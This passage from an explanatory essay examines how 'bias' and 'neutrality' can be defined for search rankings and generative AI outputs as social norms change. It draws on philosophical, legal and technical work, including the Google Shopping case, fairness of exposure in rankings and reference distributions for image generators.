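# What counts as a biased or neutral output in search and generative AI when social norms change

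## What does it mean to call an output biased or neutral?

People accuse both search engines and generative AI models of bias. A search engine is a ranking system, which orders existing pages or pictures in response to a query. A chatbot or image generator is a generative system, which produces new text or pictures in response to a prompt. Anyone who calls an output biased is comparing it with a reference standard, an idea of what an unbiased output would have been. People disagree about which standard is right, and the standards change as society changes in who does which job, which words people find acceptable, how they categorize one another, and what they think is fair.

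Suppose that 95 of the first 100 photographs in an image search for "nurse" show women, in a country where 85 of every 100 nurses are women. One user complains that the page is inaccurate because it shows ten women too many. Another thinks the page should show about as many men as women, whether or not that is accurate, because boys who see the current results learn that nursing is not for them. A third sees no problem, because the engine has only found the photographs that websites publish and people click on. A fourth complains only after the company adjusts the page to half women and half men, and accuses it of rigging the results. The same people would have the same argument about a search for "CEO" that showed mostly men.

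Those figures are hypothetical, but studies have found a similar pattern in real search results. *Competent Men and Warm Women* (Otterbacher, Bates and Clough, 2017) describes a study in which Kay and colleagues compared Google's image results for occupations with labour statistics. The results exaggerated the stereotypes, and a search for "doctor" returned fewer women than the statistics would predict. Otterbacher and colleagues searched Bing's British service for "person", a query that names no occupation. Of the photographs it returned, 27% showed only women or girls and 55% only men or boys. They also found that Bing's pictures of "competent" women were less likely to portray them positively, in terms of status or power, than its pictures of "competent" men, a difference that counting women and men would not reveal.

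### How each kind of system arrives at an output

Ranking systems choose among things that already exist. Programs crawl the web and gather pages into an index, and when a query arrives the engine scores and sorts the candidates. Early web engines scored a page mainly by how many people visited it and how many other pages linked to it, much as academics judge a paper by its citations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics*. Later engines also guessed what each user wanted. A search for "eagles" may lead a birdwatcher to the Audubon Society, a sports fan to a Philadelphia football team and a rock fan to a band. Image results can be skewed by sex even if no step in this procedure refers to the sex of the person in a photograph, because the ranking can depend on which photographs exist, which pages link to them and which ones people click.

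A generative system produces each answer afresh instead of retrieving a finished one. Training adjusts a text model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next in a huge body of text. Developers then shift those probabilities in post-training, using human or automated feedback. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a story has reached the words "The nurse picked up", and the model gives "her" a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.4 (ignoring every other word). About six stories in ten will then have a female nurse.

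Operators can change how skewed the output is without retraining the model. A setting called the temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the share of female nurses stays at 60%. At T = 0.5 it becomes 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. Many image generators also start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt, so the same prompt can produce a different nurse when the starting noise is different.

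The word "output" can refer to a single result or to a pattern across many. One picture of a female nurse is not skewed. The prompt "a nurse" is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open the attribute in dispute, and the generator has to draw somebody. Any skew would be in the pattern across many pictures, and small batches are poor evidence of it. A generator that was equally likely to draw a man or a woman would still produce seven or more of the same sex in about a third of batches of ten. With a ranking system, the pattern may be visible on a single page, or only across many queries, users and countries. Other complaints concern a single answer. If a chatbot writes that women make poor doctors, that answer can be judged biased without a larger sample.

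The distinction between search and generative AI now also applies within many search pages, since Bing and Google both include generated answers in their search products.

### Three things people mean by bias

The word "bias" entered English in the 1500s, and its relevant modern uses descend from lawn bowling, where a biased ball was not considered defective. Kelly (2022) explains in *Bias* that makers weighted one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it would curve as it rolled.

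Statisticians still use "bias" in a similar sense. They call an estimate biased if its average over many samples is above or below the true value, and the bias is the difference. The complaint that 95 is not 85 is about bias in this sense. It identifies a distance from a target share, which is not an accusation until someone adds a reason why the distance is bad.

Biases can be harmless or even useful. Antony (2022) notes that a bias is just a tendency, and that there is nothing wrong in itself with a coin that favours one face. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) describes biases that people could not do without. For example, the visual system assumes that light comes from above, which helps it settle on one of the many scenes that could have produced the light reaching the eye. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that machine learning also needs bias, because a learning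 algorithm cannot generalise to new cases without assumptions that go beyond its data, known as its "inductive bias".

On Johnson's "functional" account, bias is whatever leads to one conclusion when the evidence fits several equally well. The prompt "a nurse" matches that description fairly closely, since it doesn't specify gender. An image can occasionally leave gender open too, though a photograph rarely does. In more than half of the sketches that Bing returned for "person", Otterbacher and colleagues' annotators could not tell the gender of the figure, which was typically a stick man.

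In public argument, calling an output biased usually means that it treats people unfairly. The standard definition of this sense in computing comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* by Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996). After examining 17 systems from different fields, they reserved the word for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This excludes one-off faults and regular distinctions that have a good reason behind them. They consider discrimination unfair when a system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate".

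Friedman and Nissenbaum also sort biases by origin. They call a bias preexisting if it comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, technical if it comes from the constraints of the technology, and emergent if it arises in the context of use. An emergent bias can appear without any fault in the original design, because a system that fit the society it was built for can stay the same while that society changes.

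The definition's weak point is the phrase "unreasonable or inappropriate", which depends on a theory of fairness that the definition does not contain. Some theories of discrimination cannot fill this gap. *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination* (Munch and Steglich-Petersen, 2025) explains the wrong of discrimination as the flaw of being biased, so using both definitions would be circular. Deciding which differences in treatment are acceptable requires a standard independent of both.

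### Kelly's account, and what it leaves open

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, defines an objectionable bias as a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. A referee who tends to favour one team is biased because they depart from a norm of impartiality, while one who makes random mistakes is just bad at the job. In the pejorative sense, calling something biased criticises it for departing from what Kelly calls a genuine norm. A bent coin is biased only in a non-pejorative sense, because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin, and calling it biased is not a criticism.

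People who always mispronounce "Gödel", or always make the same slip in long division, depart systematically from a standard, but it would be odd to call them biased. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a referee who always mistakes one kind of basketball foul for another, but does so equally often against both teams. Kelly replies that he is offering an "explication", a sharpened concept that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer answers that systematic errors of logic are not a marginal case, and this seems right.

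Those cases don't involve unequal treatment, but Kelly's account covers that too. He thinks many biases violate symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. An image generator that drew six fingers on every hand would be making a mistake, but people would call it biased if it drew them only on women's hands, because that would violate symmetry. To apply this requirement, though, somebody has to decide which similarities count, since cases are alike only in some respects.

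The same review raises a problem that also applies to trained models, though the review does not discuss them. People once concluded from the evidence they had that the sun went round the earth. Kelly seems to say they were biased, because they departed from a norm of truth. The reviewer says they were not, because the norm that applies to believers is to follow the evidence. Similarly, a model that exactly reproduces the proportions in outdated training data can be both unbiased by the standard of fidelity to the data and biased by the standard of accuracy about the present world.

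Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that Kelly's distinction between two senses of "bias" fails in both places where Kelly relies on it, his defence against the counterexamples and his reply to scepticism about the external world. Berker also doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. An engineer who reports that a model is "biased towards female nurses", for example, may only mean to describe frequencies. If Berker is right, the engineer has either made an accusation or used the wrong word. Even if Kelly is right, many listeners will hear an accusation, so it is safer to write "skewed" for the frequency and keep "biased" for the accusation.

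On either view, a claim of bias is incomplete until the speaker names the reference standard. The psychologist Stafford makes this point in *good bias* about research on human judgement, where identifying a bias means assuming a standard that people fail to meet. That standard was often logic or probability, and hardly anyone noticed the assumption. In the nurse example, the need for a standard is much harder to miss. The page is biased relative to the workforce, more biased relative to an equal split, and perhaps not biased at all relative to the photographs on the web, and these statements are all compatible. Johnson argues that many disputes over bias arise because the parties disagree about which norms are genuine, so each finds the other's judgement slanted.

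Naming the standard does not justify it. Two people can agree that the page departs from an equal split and still disagree about whether the split should be equal. But once they have named the standard, they can argue about it directly instead of mistaking their disagreement for one about arithmetic.

### Neutral process, neutral outcome, neutral effect

"Neutral" has the same gap, and people also apply the word to three different stages, which are the process, the outcome and the effect. The process is how and why a system selects or composes an output. The outcome is what appears on the screen. The effect is what then happens to users and to the people in the pictures.

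Political philosophers worked out a similar division for governments. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes a state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the effects it can expect the policy to have. A state can be neutral in one of these and partial in another. For example, legislators with no view on whether the majority church's teachings are true might establish that church only because they expect the link to make the state look more legitimate. Their intentions would be neutral between religions, but the policy would plainly favour one. Patten proposes judging neutrality by the policy, according to whether the state helps or hinders rival ways of life equally.

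Johnson gives an example closer to computing. An evaluator decides on applications to a mathematics programme from test scores alone, without seeing the applicants' gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, the evaluator will reject more of them. Johnson argues that this can still be a form of gender bias, because the wider discrimination explains the scores and, through them, the decisions.

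The nurse page can be neutral in process, outcome or effects without being neutral in all three. An engine that ranks by links and clicks, with no information about sex, has a neutral process in one clear sense and returns 95 women. If the company reorders the page to show 50 women and 50 men, the outcome is neutral by the standard of an equal split, but the process now sorts people by sex. The reordered page may lead some users to believe, falsely, that half of all nurses are men, and others to stop assuming that a man in scrubs must be a doctor. Patten notes that neutrality of effects requires an appropriate baseline, which here could be what users believed before the search, what is true, or what they would have believed with no search engine.

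Neutrality can be real even though somebody's values always decide which kind to pursue. Patten gives the example of a country that might stay neutral between two others because it wants to keep the friendship of a third. Its motive is partial, but it is still neutral. Neutrality can be a "downstream" value, one that follows from other values and sometimes gives way to them. The comparison with search is limited, because a search company does not owe its users everything that a state owes its citizens. But a ranking can likewise be sex-blind even if the choice to make it so rests on a value judgement.

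### Social norms

Many reference standards depend on social norms, a group's shared expectations about how people should act, speak and treat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against confusing norms with common habits, such as brushing your teeth in the morning, which most people do regardless of what their neighbours do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should.

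There are at least four things to distinguish: what people do, what they personally think people ought to do, what they expect others to do, and what they think others approve of. These can differ widely. In a 1972 study, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. If asked about the prevailing norm, they would have described one stricter than their own opinions.

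The share of men in nursing is a fact about behaviour, whereas people's views on whether men should feel free to join are normative beliefs, which can change years before or after the workforce does. Otterbacher and colleagues cite research that found this kind of mismatch. As more women took on leadership roles, beliefs about what women are like shifted, but beliefs about what women should be like stayed largely traditional. Norms can also collapse quickly. The encyclopedia's examples are smoking in public without asking and using gendered language, both of which went from unremarkable to objectionable.

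A social norm in this sense is not necessarily a genuine norm in Kelly's sense. If a society disapproves of male nurses, a search engine that hid every photograph of one would comply with that social norm, but few people would call its results unbiased for that reason. Whether genuine norms can also change with opinion is a further dispute. Kelly does expect later generations to find some of our present biases obvious, and thinks we miss them now partly because the people we admire share them.

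## Can a ranking be neutral?

Relevance is an obvious candidate for a standard of neutrality that doesn't depend on what a society approves of. A search engine's job is to find pages relevant to a query, so a neutral engine would rank pages by relevance alone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company already does this. Critics have demanded for years that Google rank pages this way because they think it doesn't.

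The demand for neutral search rankings began with Foundem, a British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff started in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to a rank in the 70s. It stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's engine, so a sudden drop in quality probably doesn't explain the fall, as the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023) notes in *Algorithmic neutrality*. The site never recovered from the loss of traffic. In 2009 Adam Raff took the case to the New York Times, in an article that the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2014) discusses in *Speech Engines*. Raff called for "search neutrality", under which engines would have no editorial policies except that results be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance".

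The US Federal Trade Commission investigated complaints of this kind and dropped them in early 2013. But the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) announced a fine of €2.42 billion and gave Google 90 days to stop favouring its own shopping service. Google appealed twice and lost. *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) describes how Google, in 13 countries, displayed its own comparison service prominently, in boxes with pictures and text, and showed rival services as plain blue links. A Google spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company had changed its approach in 2017 and had since generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services.

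The court did not adopt the Raffs' principle. It accepted that a dominant company doesn't automatically break competition law by favouring its own products, and it ruled against Google because of the features of this market and the circumstances of the case. Part of the problem was unequal treatment, since Google's algorithms could push rivals' links down the page but not Google's own boxes. A company can fix that by applying the same rules to every site, but it would still have to decide what the rules should reward.

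### Why relevance can't settle the order

Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine could give the Raffs the neutrality they asked for, so Google's claim to be neutral must be false. He starts from a general idea of neutrality, in which a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. A tour guide who takes visitors to shops that pay a kickback is not neutral, because the guide's interest in income has interfered with the aim of showing people the sights. Many photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes, so they aren't neutral either, though few people mind.

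On the usual view, the aim of a search engine is relevance. Google also aims to make money, but Phillips-Brown means the aim that every search engine has, and a search engine need not make money. So a ranking is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects the order.

But relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and the engine has two pages to rank. One explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember. The other briefly covers Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative, but the second is about a more salient storm. Phillips-Brown also lists "aboutness" (how far a page concerns the search term itself) and similarity, which would favour a page that mentions tornadoes over one that mentions forest fires.

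Suppose, as an invented example, that the long page scores 9 out of 10 for informativeness and 3 for salience, while the short page scores 4 and 9. The short page ranks higher, by 6.5 to 6, if the two dimensions count equally, but the long page ranks higher, by 6.6 to 6, if informativeness counts for 60% and salience for 40%. The order changes when the weight on informativeness passes 6/11, or about 55%.

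An engineer told to rank by relevance still has to choose a weight, because the instruction doesn't specify one. Phillips-Brown holds that no weighting is privileged, which makes the two pages incomparable, meaning that neither is more relevant overall and they aren't equally relevant either. The engine must still put one of them first. Since relevance doesn't determine which, the order has to depend on some other value, and the ranking is not neutral.

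Some pairs of pages are comparable. For the query "LeBron James", a page about the basketball player is better than a philosopher's professional website on every dimension, so it ranks higher whatever weights are chosen. The argument holds as long as some other pairs are incomparable.

The claim that no weighting is privileged is the step most open to attack. Phillips-Brown acknowledges that some philosophers, including Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, argue that such comparisons do have answers. If they are right, there could be a correct weighting, and an engineer could try to find it without consulting any other value. But nobody knows how to find it, so although neutrality would be possible in principle, no one could tell whether a search engine had achieved it.

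In practice the weights come partly from people's judgements. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies tune and evaluate their ranking algorithms with human ratings of how relevant each result is. The raters follow written guidelines, and Google's run to 168 pages. Guidelines this detailed on what makes a good result look a lot like an editorial policy, though there is nothing sinister about that.

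### Letting the searcher or a lottery decide

Perhaps the searcher's purpose can determine the weights in a ranking. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. Two people could type the same question with these two purposes, and different pages would be relevant to each.

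Phillips-Brown accepts this and agrees that some purposes may completely determine the weights, but he replies that others are too open-ended to do so. For example, a child who has just become curious about hurricanes has no particular facts in mind, and that curiosity doesn't determine whether Katrina should count for more than the physics of storms.

The reply works, but it makes the size of the problem depend on how people search. A search for a library's opening hours leaves little to weigh in ranking the results. Phillips-Brown suspects that many searches are partly exploratory, though he offers no data and his argument doesn't require any. The objection also faces a practical difficulty, because an engine has to infer the purpose from a few words and any data it has about the user. If Sutton and the priest type the same query and get the same results, somebody has decided whose purpose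 to put first.

Another proposal is to choose the weights at random, on the grounds that a lottery favours nobody. Phillips-Brown answers with the example of a newspaper that has room to interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. The paper could draw one name from the six, or it could toss a coin between the parties and then draw a name from the party that wins the toss.

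| How the newspaper draws | Each Democrat's chance | Each Republican's chance | Chance that the interview goes to a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name from all six | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Party first, then a name | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The single draw is neutral between candidates but favours the Republicans as a party, while the coin toss is neutral between parties but gives each Democrat twice the chance of each Republican. No lottery can be neutral in both ways here, because equal chances for individuals produce equal chances for groups only when the groups are the same size. Even with three candidates from each party, the same problem would arise if neutrality between men and women also mattered to the paper and only one of the six candidates were a woman.

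The same thing happens with the two hurricane pages. If the engine tosses a coin between them, the long page comes first half the time. If it instead picks the weight on informativeness uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the long page comes first only when the weight exceeds 6/11, which is about 45% of the time. Both procedures are random, but they give different results. Somebody has to decide what to randomise over, and people's views on which divisions matter (party, sex, race, size of business) change with social norms.

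### The bias that engines can avoid

Phillips-Brown's answer to the worry that every search engine is biased is that complaints can still have a point, because engines can avoid one kind of bias even if they can't avoid another. A draft of May 2023 calls the avoidable kind "failing-on-its-own-terms bias". An engine that aims at relevance has this bias if it systematically ranks certain kinds of pages higher or lower than their relevance warrants. This can happen only where pages can be compared for relevance, because otherwise there is no right order. The draft's other category, "other-values bias", covers any influence from values besides relevance, and some influence of that kind is inevitable.

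The final version draws the line differently. An outside value *overrides* relevance when it makes the engine put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and it *supplements* relevance when it decides between pages that are incomparable. Overriding is avoidable, since Google could have declined to rank its shopping service above more relevant pages. Supplementing is unavoidable, so it makes no sense to complain that an engine let an outside value in, but people can still object to the value it used. For example, when pages that discourage suicide and pages that describe methods are incomparable in relevance to a search for "suicide", an engine can put the discouraging ones first to save lives, or it can put first whichever ones earn more from advertising. People could reasonably object if the company chose the advertising.

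The change of definition matters when nobody intended the errors. The draft's definition requires only a pattern of errors, whereas overriding requires that an outside value caused them. The draft's definition is easier to use in an audit because an auditor can measure a pattern without finding out what the company intended.

Phillips-Brown suggests that companies and critics could retreat to "local" neutrality, which excludes one kind of value instead of all of them. Google could promise that its own financial interests play no role in its rankings, and keep that promise, but small firms like Foundem might still lose out. Small firms tend to be less salient than large ones, so an engine that weights salience heavily will rank them low even if its owner gains nothing. Unless a firm's pages were less relevant under every weighting, it would have a fair complaint, because relevance did not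 require that weighting and the company could have picked another.

### Noble's searches and the Holocaust query

In 2011 the information scholar Safiya Noble searched for "black girls" while looking for activities to do with her teenage nieces. The top results were all highly sexualised pages. One defence of the search engine is that it gave most people who typed those words what they wanted. The philosopher Jessie Munton examines this defence in *Answering machines* (2022) and asks who this majority is. Black women and girls probably far outnumber the people whose searches produced those results. The majority includes only people who had typed the phrase, and it isn't obvious why their habits should decide what everyone else sees.

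In a draft paper, Phillips-Brown interprets Noble's complaint as being that search engines fail by their own standards. Sexualised pages may be relevant to somebody looking for pornography, but useless to somebody planning a day out with nieces or researching civil rights. On 19 July 2022, Phillips-Brown searched for "Filipina girls" on Google, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Bing, and all four returned sexualised results. In one search, three of the top four pages were about dating Filipina women or what they like in bed. Munton wrote in the same year that such pages no longer came first for "black girls" or similar terms. The two accounts don't fully agree, possibly because companies had fixed the queries that drew publicity and left others alone.

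The draft's diagnosis is incomplete because relevance to a purpose can't determine whose purpose a search engine should serve. If a student and a man looking for a date type the same two words, the engine can't tell them apart, so a page that fails one of them may serve the other very well. Calling the results a failure when they serve only the man assumes that the student's purpose deserves at least some of the page. That seems right, and a mixed page would be only slightly less useful to the man, but it is still a judgement about whom to serve.

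The Holocaust query failed in another way, because its top result was directly relevant but false. In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page on Stormfront, a white supremacist site, that listed reasons to believe it hadn't. Google changed its algorithm later that month.

Whether this counts as a failure by the engine's own standard depends on what the engine was designed to do. Phillips-Brown's draft allows for engines designed to return results that are credible as well as relevant, and an engine of that kind clearly failed. If the engine was designed only for relevance, the verdict depends on the searcher. It failed someone who asked sincerely, because that person needed a true answer. But it gave a Holocaust denier the material they were looking for, and moving the page down would have made the results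 less relevant to them.

It should move the page down anyway. Phillips-Brown makes a similar point about engines that refuse to return child sexual abuse material, even though it is relevant to the people who search for it. These engines aren't neutral, and they are better because they refuse. Once neutrality stops being the ideal, a company can defend such a decision as a good one instead of pretending it didn't make one.

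### In defence of editors

Some legal scholars think that search engines should be slow to overrule their users. Grimmelmann, in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), describes a growing group of websites, consumer advocates and academics who think dominant engines are so powerful that they must be neutral. Grimmelmann doubts that neutrality is what these engines need. In a passage quoted by Phillips-Brown, Grimmelmann points out that critics attacked Google both for showing antisemitic sites to American users and for not showing them to German users. Users differ in whether they want to see those sites. Grimmelmann considers it a profound social good to help people find what they want, and "a serious intrusion of personal autonomy" to tell them what they should see.

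*Speech Engines* sets out the legal consequences of three views of what a search engine is. If it is a conduit that only connects users to websites, Foundem should win its case, as long as its site really was better than the alternatives. If it is an editor, like a newspaper deciding what goes on the front page, Foundem loses at once, because the US Constitution protects Google's right to its opinion. Google has used both views. When a children's website sued over its ranking in 2006, a Google lawyer called the company's evaluation of sites "entirely subjective". When a former German first lady sued in 2012 over autocomplete suggestions that linked her name to prostitution, Google said the suggestions came from "several objective factors".

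Grimmelmann prefers to think of the search engine as an advisor. No website has a right to the top place, because users want different things and either tomato.com or tomato.org could be the right answer to "tomato". But an advisor owes its client honesty, so Google deceives its users if it shows tomato.com while knowing that most of them would prefer tomato.org. The standard is the engine's own best estimate of what its users want, which a regulator with access to the company's data could check. Noble's results might still pass, though, because an engine can be honest with the majority of people who type a phrase and give everyone else a terrible answer.

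Another legal scholar, Eric Goldman, goes further in defence of editorial control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls search engine bias "necessary and desirable", since an engine that made no editorial judgements would be of little use. He also expected personalised results to end the contest for a single top spot, because different users would see different top results. The encyclopedia calls it paradoxical to cure a lack of objectivity with more subjectivity. This is less paradoxical if objectivity was never the goal, but personalisation doesn't help when the engine misjudges the user, or when the complaint is about what the public as a whole sees.

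The case for editorial freedom is also stronger where users can easily leave. Phillips-Brown, borrowing from Goldman, imagines a market of forty search engines, each handling less than 3% of searches, in which some openly favour their own products. That could be fair, because anyone who dislikes the favouritism can use another engine. Foundem had no such market. It kept its ranking on two rival engines, but losing Google's traffic still ruined it.

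Introna and Nissenbaum argued in 2000 that search engines systematically gave prominence to some kinds of site at the expense of others, and that competition would not solve this even if it existed. They reasoned that engines competing for popularity cater to majority interests and have little reason to list sites for people with rare interests or little money. They saw access to the web as a public good that society should not leave entirely to the market. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had shared part of this worry in 1998, when they wrote that they expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

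### A standard that doesn't depend on the user

Nobody can read all the information available, so a right of access to it is not much use without some idea of which information people should have access to. Introna and Nissenbaum's political argument depends, Munton thinks, on an account of which information that is, and Munton tries to supply one. The account proposes that some information ought to appear in response to a query even if the user doesn't want it, for reasons that concern knowledge and are separate from moral or political ones.

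On Munton's account, a search engine has to identify a question and then point to pages that answer it. A question divides up the ways the world might be, as "What's for tea?" separates the possibilities in which tea is fish fingers from those in which it is spaghetti. A remark is relevant if it helps show which possibility is real, so "fish fingers" is relevant and a summary of the novel you are reading is not. A good engine ranks pages by how efficiently they do this. For "how to cook devilled eggs", it should put good recipes first. For "devilled eggs" alone, it should cover a range of reasonable questions, including what they are, where they come from and how they got their name.

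Once the question is fixed, the user's preferences no longer affect which results are good. Whether the Holocaust happened is a question with a true answer, so a page that leads readers to the wrong one is a bad result even if the person asking enjoys it. This standard improves on measuring user satisfaction, and it explains why the Stormfront result was wrong without appealing to anyone's politics.

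Ranking results requires interpreting the query, which is the harder part. "Are the tiger cubs safe?" could mean that they might bite or that something might hurt them. If people always take it the second way, it becomes easier to think of information about the cubs' health and harder to think of information about their teeth. Munton argues that search engines have this effect on a vast scale. An engine that always treats "black girls" as a request for pornography makes other information about black girls harder to find, and implies that society values them for their sexual properties. With enough repetition, this can help lead society to value them that way.

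Munton suggests comparing engines by how much information they make accessible, as one might compare transport systems by how well they serve all parts of a city. Other things being equal, a system that neglects some districts is worse. The comparison is helpful, but it has the same problem as the newspaper. Whether an engine covers a subject evenly depends on how someone has divided up the subject, just as whether transport serves a city's districts equally depends on where their boundaries are. Munton accepts that knowledge-based standards can't resolve this, because they don't determine which ends we should care about.

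Coghlan and colleagues illustrate the same choice with four possible roles for a search engine: Customer Servant, Librarian, Journalist and Teacher. A Customer Servant returns results that match the query literally. A Librarian tries to work out what the person really wants, and may use earlier searches to do so. Because these roles have different aims, an engine designed for one can look biased to someone who expected another.

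*Lecture I* (2024), on how algorithms govern people, treats neutral outcomes as unattainable but keeps neutral justification as a goal. This means basing decisions on reasons that people can broadly agree on instead of imposing the majority's values. Algorithms make this harder, according to the lecture, because their designers have to settle every option in advance, including the awkward questions. For search, the idea would favour reasons such as "this page answers the question accurately" over "this page supports our view of the family". It will be least useful where people disagree about which reasons they share.

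### Sharing out attention

Ranking results would be a problem even with a perfect measure of relevance, because a ranked list turns small differences in quality into large differences in attention. Coghlan and colleagues report that people give most of their attention to the top result and rapidly less to the ones below. Few people go past the six or seven results that fit on a desktop screen, and even fewer open a second page.

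Suppose an engine ranks four items by relevance, two from group A and two from group B. A common formula sets the attention at rank *j* to 1/log₂(1 + *j*).

| Rank | Group | Relevance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | B | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Group A gets 1.63 units of attention and group B gets 0.93. A's items are about 2.5% more relevant in total but receive 75% more attention. The engine only sorts by relevance, so it would fully satisfy the Raffs' principle.

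Singh and Joachims proposed a fix in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018). Instead of showing everyone the same order, the engine can choose randomly among several, with probabilities that make each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. In this example, it would put A's pair first in about 52 of every 100 searches and B's pair first in the other 48. Users would barely notice, because the order with B first scores less than 1% below the original when each result's relevance is multiplied by the attention it gets and the products are added up.

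Biega, Gummadi and Weikum apply a similar idea to individuals in *Equity of Attention* (2018). They vary the order over a long series of rankings so that each item's total attention comes close to matching its total relevance. This has the advantage of avoiding a choice of groups, which can change the measured unfairness even when no item moves. For example, if the first and fourth items formed one group and the second and third another, the two groups would have exactly the same total relevance, and the original order would give them 1.43 and 1.13 units of attention.

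Both methods need a number for what each item deserves. Sorting items requires only knowing which is more relevant, but sharing attention in proportion to relevance also requires knowing what counts as zero relevance. Suppose the company decides that anything below 0.70 is worthless and subtracts 0.70 from every score. The order of the items and the gaps between them stay the same, but A's pair should now come first on about 69 searches in 100 instead of 52. Singh and Joachims also consider giving each group the same average exposure regardless of relevance, which would put A's pair first on 50.

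The relevance scores also depend on past behaviour. If the four items were job applicants, a recruitment site might estimate their relevance from employers' past clicks. If employers had tended to pass over women, the women would have low scores, and a system that allocated attention in exact proportion to those scores would continue to put them at a disadvantage. The site could instead use expert ratings or later job performance, or give women and men equal exposure, but it would have to defend any of these as the right measure of merit. Employers who disagreed about merit would also disagree about whether the same list was biased.

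## Which mix of people should results show?

Employers who disagree about merit still have a job to fill, whereas someone who types "a doctor" into an image generator hasn't asked for a woman or a man, and either would be a good answer. But over thousands of such underspecified prompts, the generator will show some mix of people.

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines bias in a way that makes arguments about this mix easier to state. It measures how strongly a concept, such as "scientist", is associated with each of several social groups, then rescales the measurements into a list of shares, *p*, that add up to one. Bias is the divergence D(*p*, *p*₀) between *p* and a reference list, *p*₀, of the shares that would count as unbiased. For D, the paper normally uses the sum of the absolute differences between each group's observed and reference shares.

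The definition does not specify *p*₀. Bommasani and Liang argue that anyone who measures bias has to state *p*₀, and that earlier measures usually assumed equal shares without saying so.

Suppose 30 of 100 images for some occupation show women and 70 show men. Women hold 20% of the jobs in that occupation, and 25% of the pictures of it in the training data show women.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Distance | Complaint |
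|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | Too few women |
| Workforce | 20% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | Too many women |
| Training data | 25% | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | Too many women |

The same hundred pictures are biased in opposite directions, depending on the reference. The distance alone doesn't show the direction, since a set with 10% women would also be 0.20 from the workforce. The smallest distance in the table could easily be due to chance, because a generator with a 25% chance of drawing a woman in each picture would still be off from 25 women by five or more in about three out of ten batches of 100. The gap from parity is too large to be due to chance.

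### Choosing the reference

A parity target gives every listed group an equal share. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) applies this to image search: if the query doesn't mention gender, the results should be balanced between women and men. Parity needs no labour statistics, and the target for women stays at 50% however the workforce changes. It also avoids using past exclusion as a guide to new pictures. If a profession has few women because it refused to admit them for a century, that shortage is a poor reason to keep generating pictures of men.

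But someone has to list the groups, and adding one changes every group's target. With two groups, each gets 50%, and with six skin types, each gets about 17%. Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a problem. Fifty white women and fifty Black men would satisfy parity for sex, and for race if those were the only two races listed, but the set would contain no Black women or white men. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) address this by looking for the largest deviation in any group, including combinations such as Black women. They count more than seven billion combinations for 27 attributes.

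Equal shares also make more sense for some prompts and attributes than for others. In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume equal shares for all their prompts, and they give as an example of a skewed result that most models draw men for "a convict". Most convicts are men, and it's hard to see who would benefit if models drew more women. But a generator that mostly drew dark-skinned convicts would be repeating a stereotype that has done damage, so equal shares can still be a good target for skin tone.

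A proportional target copies the groups' shares in a real population. This suits a user who wants to know what the people in a job look like, but someone has to choose the population. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared generated pictures with US labour statistics, where the word "cleaner" could refer to two groups. Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. The paper used a weighted average of 46%. A generator that matched this average would overstate women's share of janitors by 17 percentage points and understate their share of maids by 43. "Scientist" has the same problem, since women are 48% of US scientists overall but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

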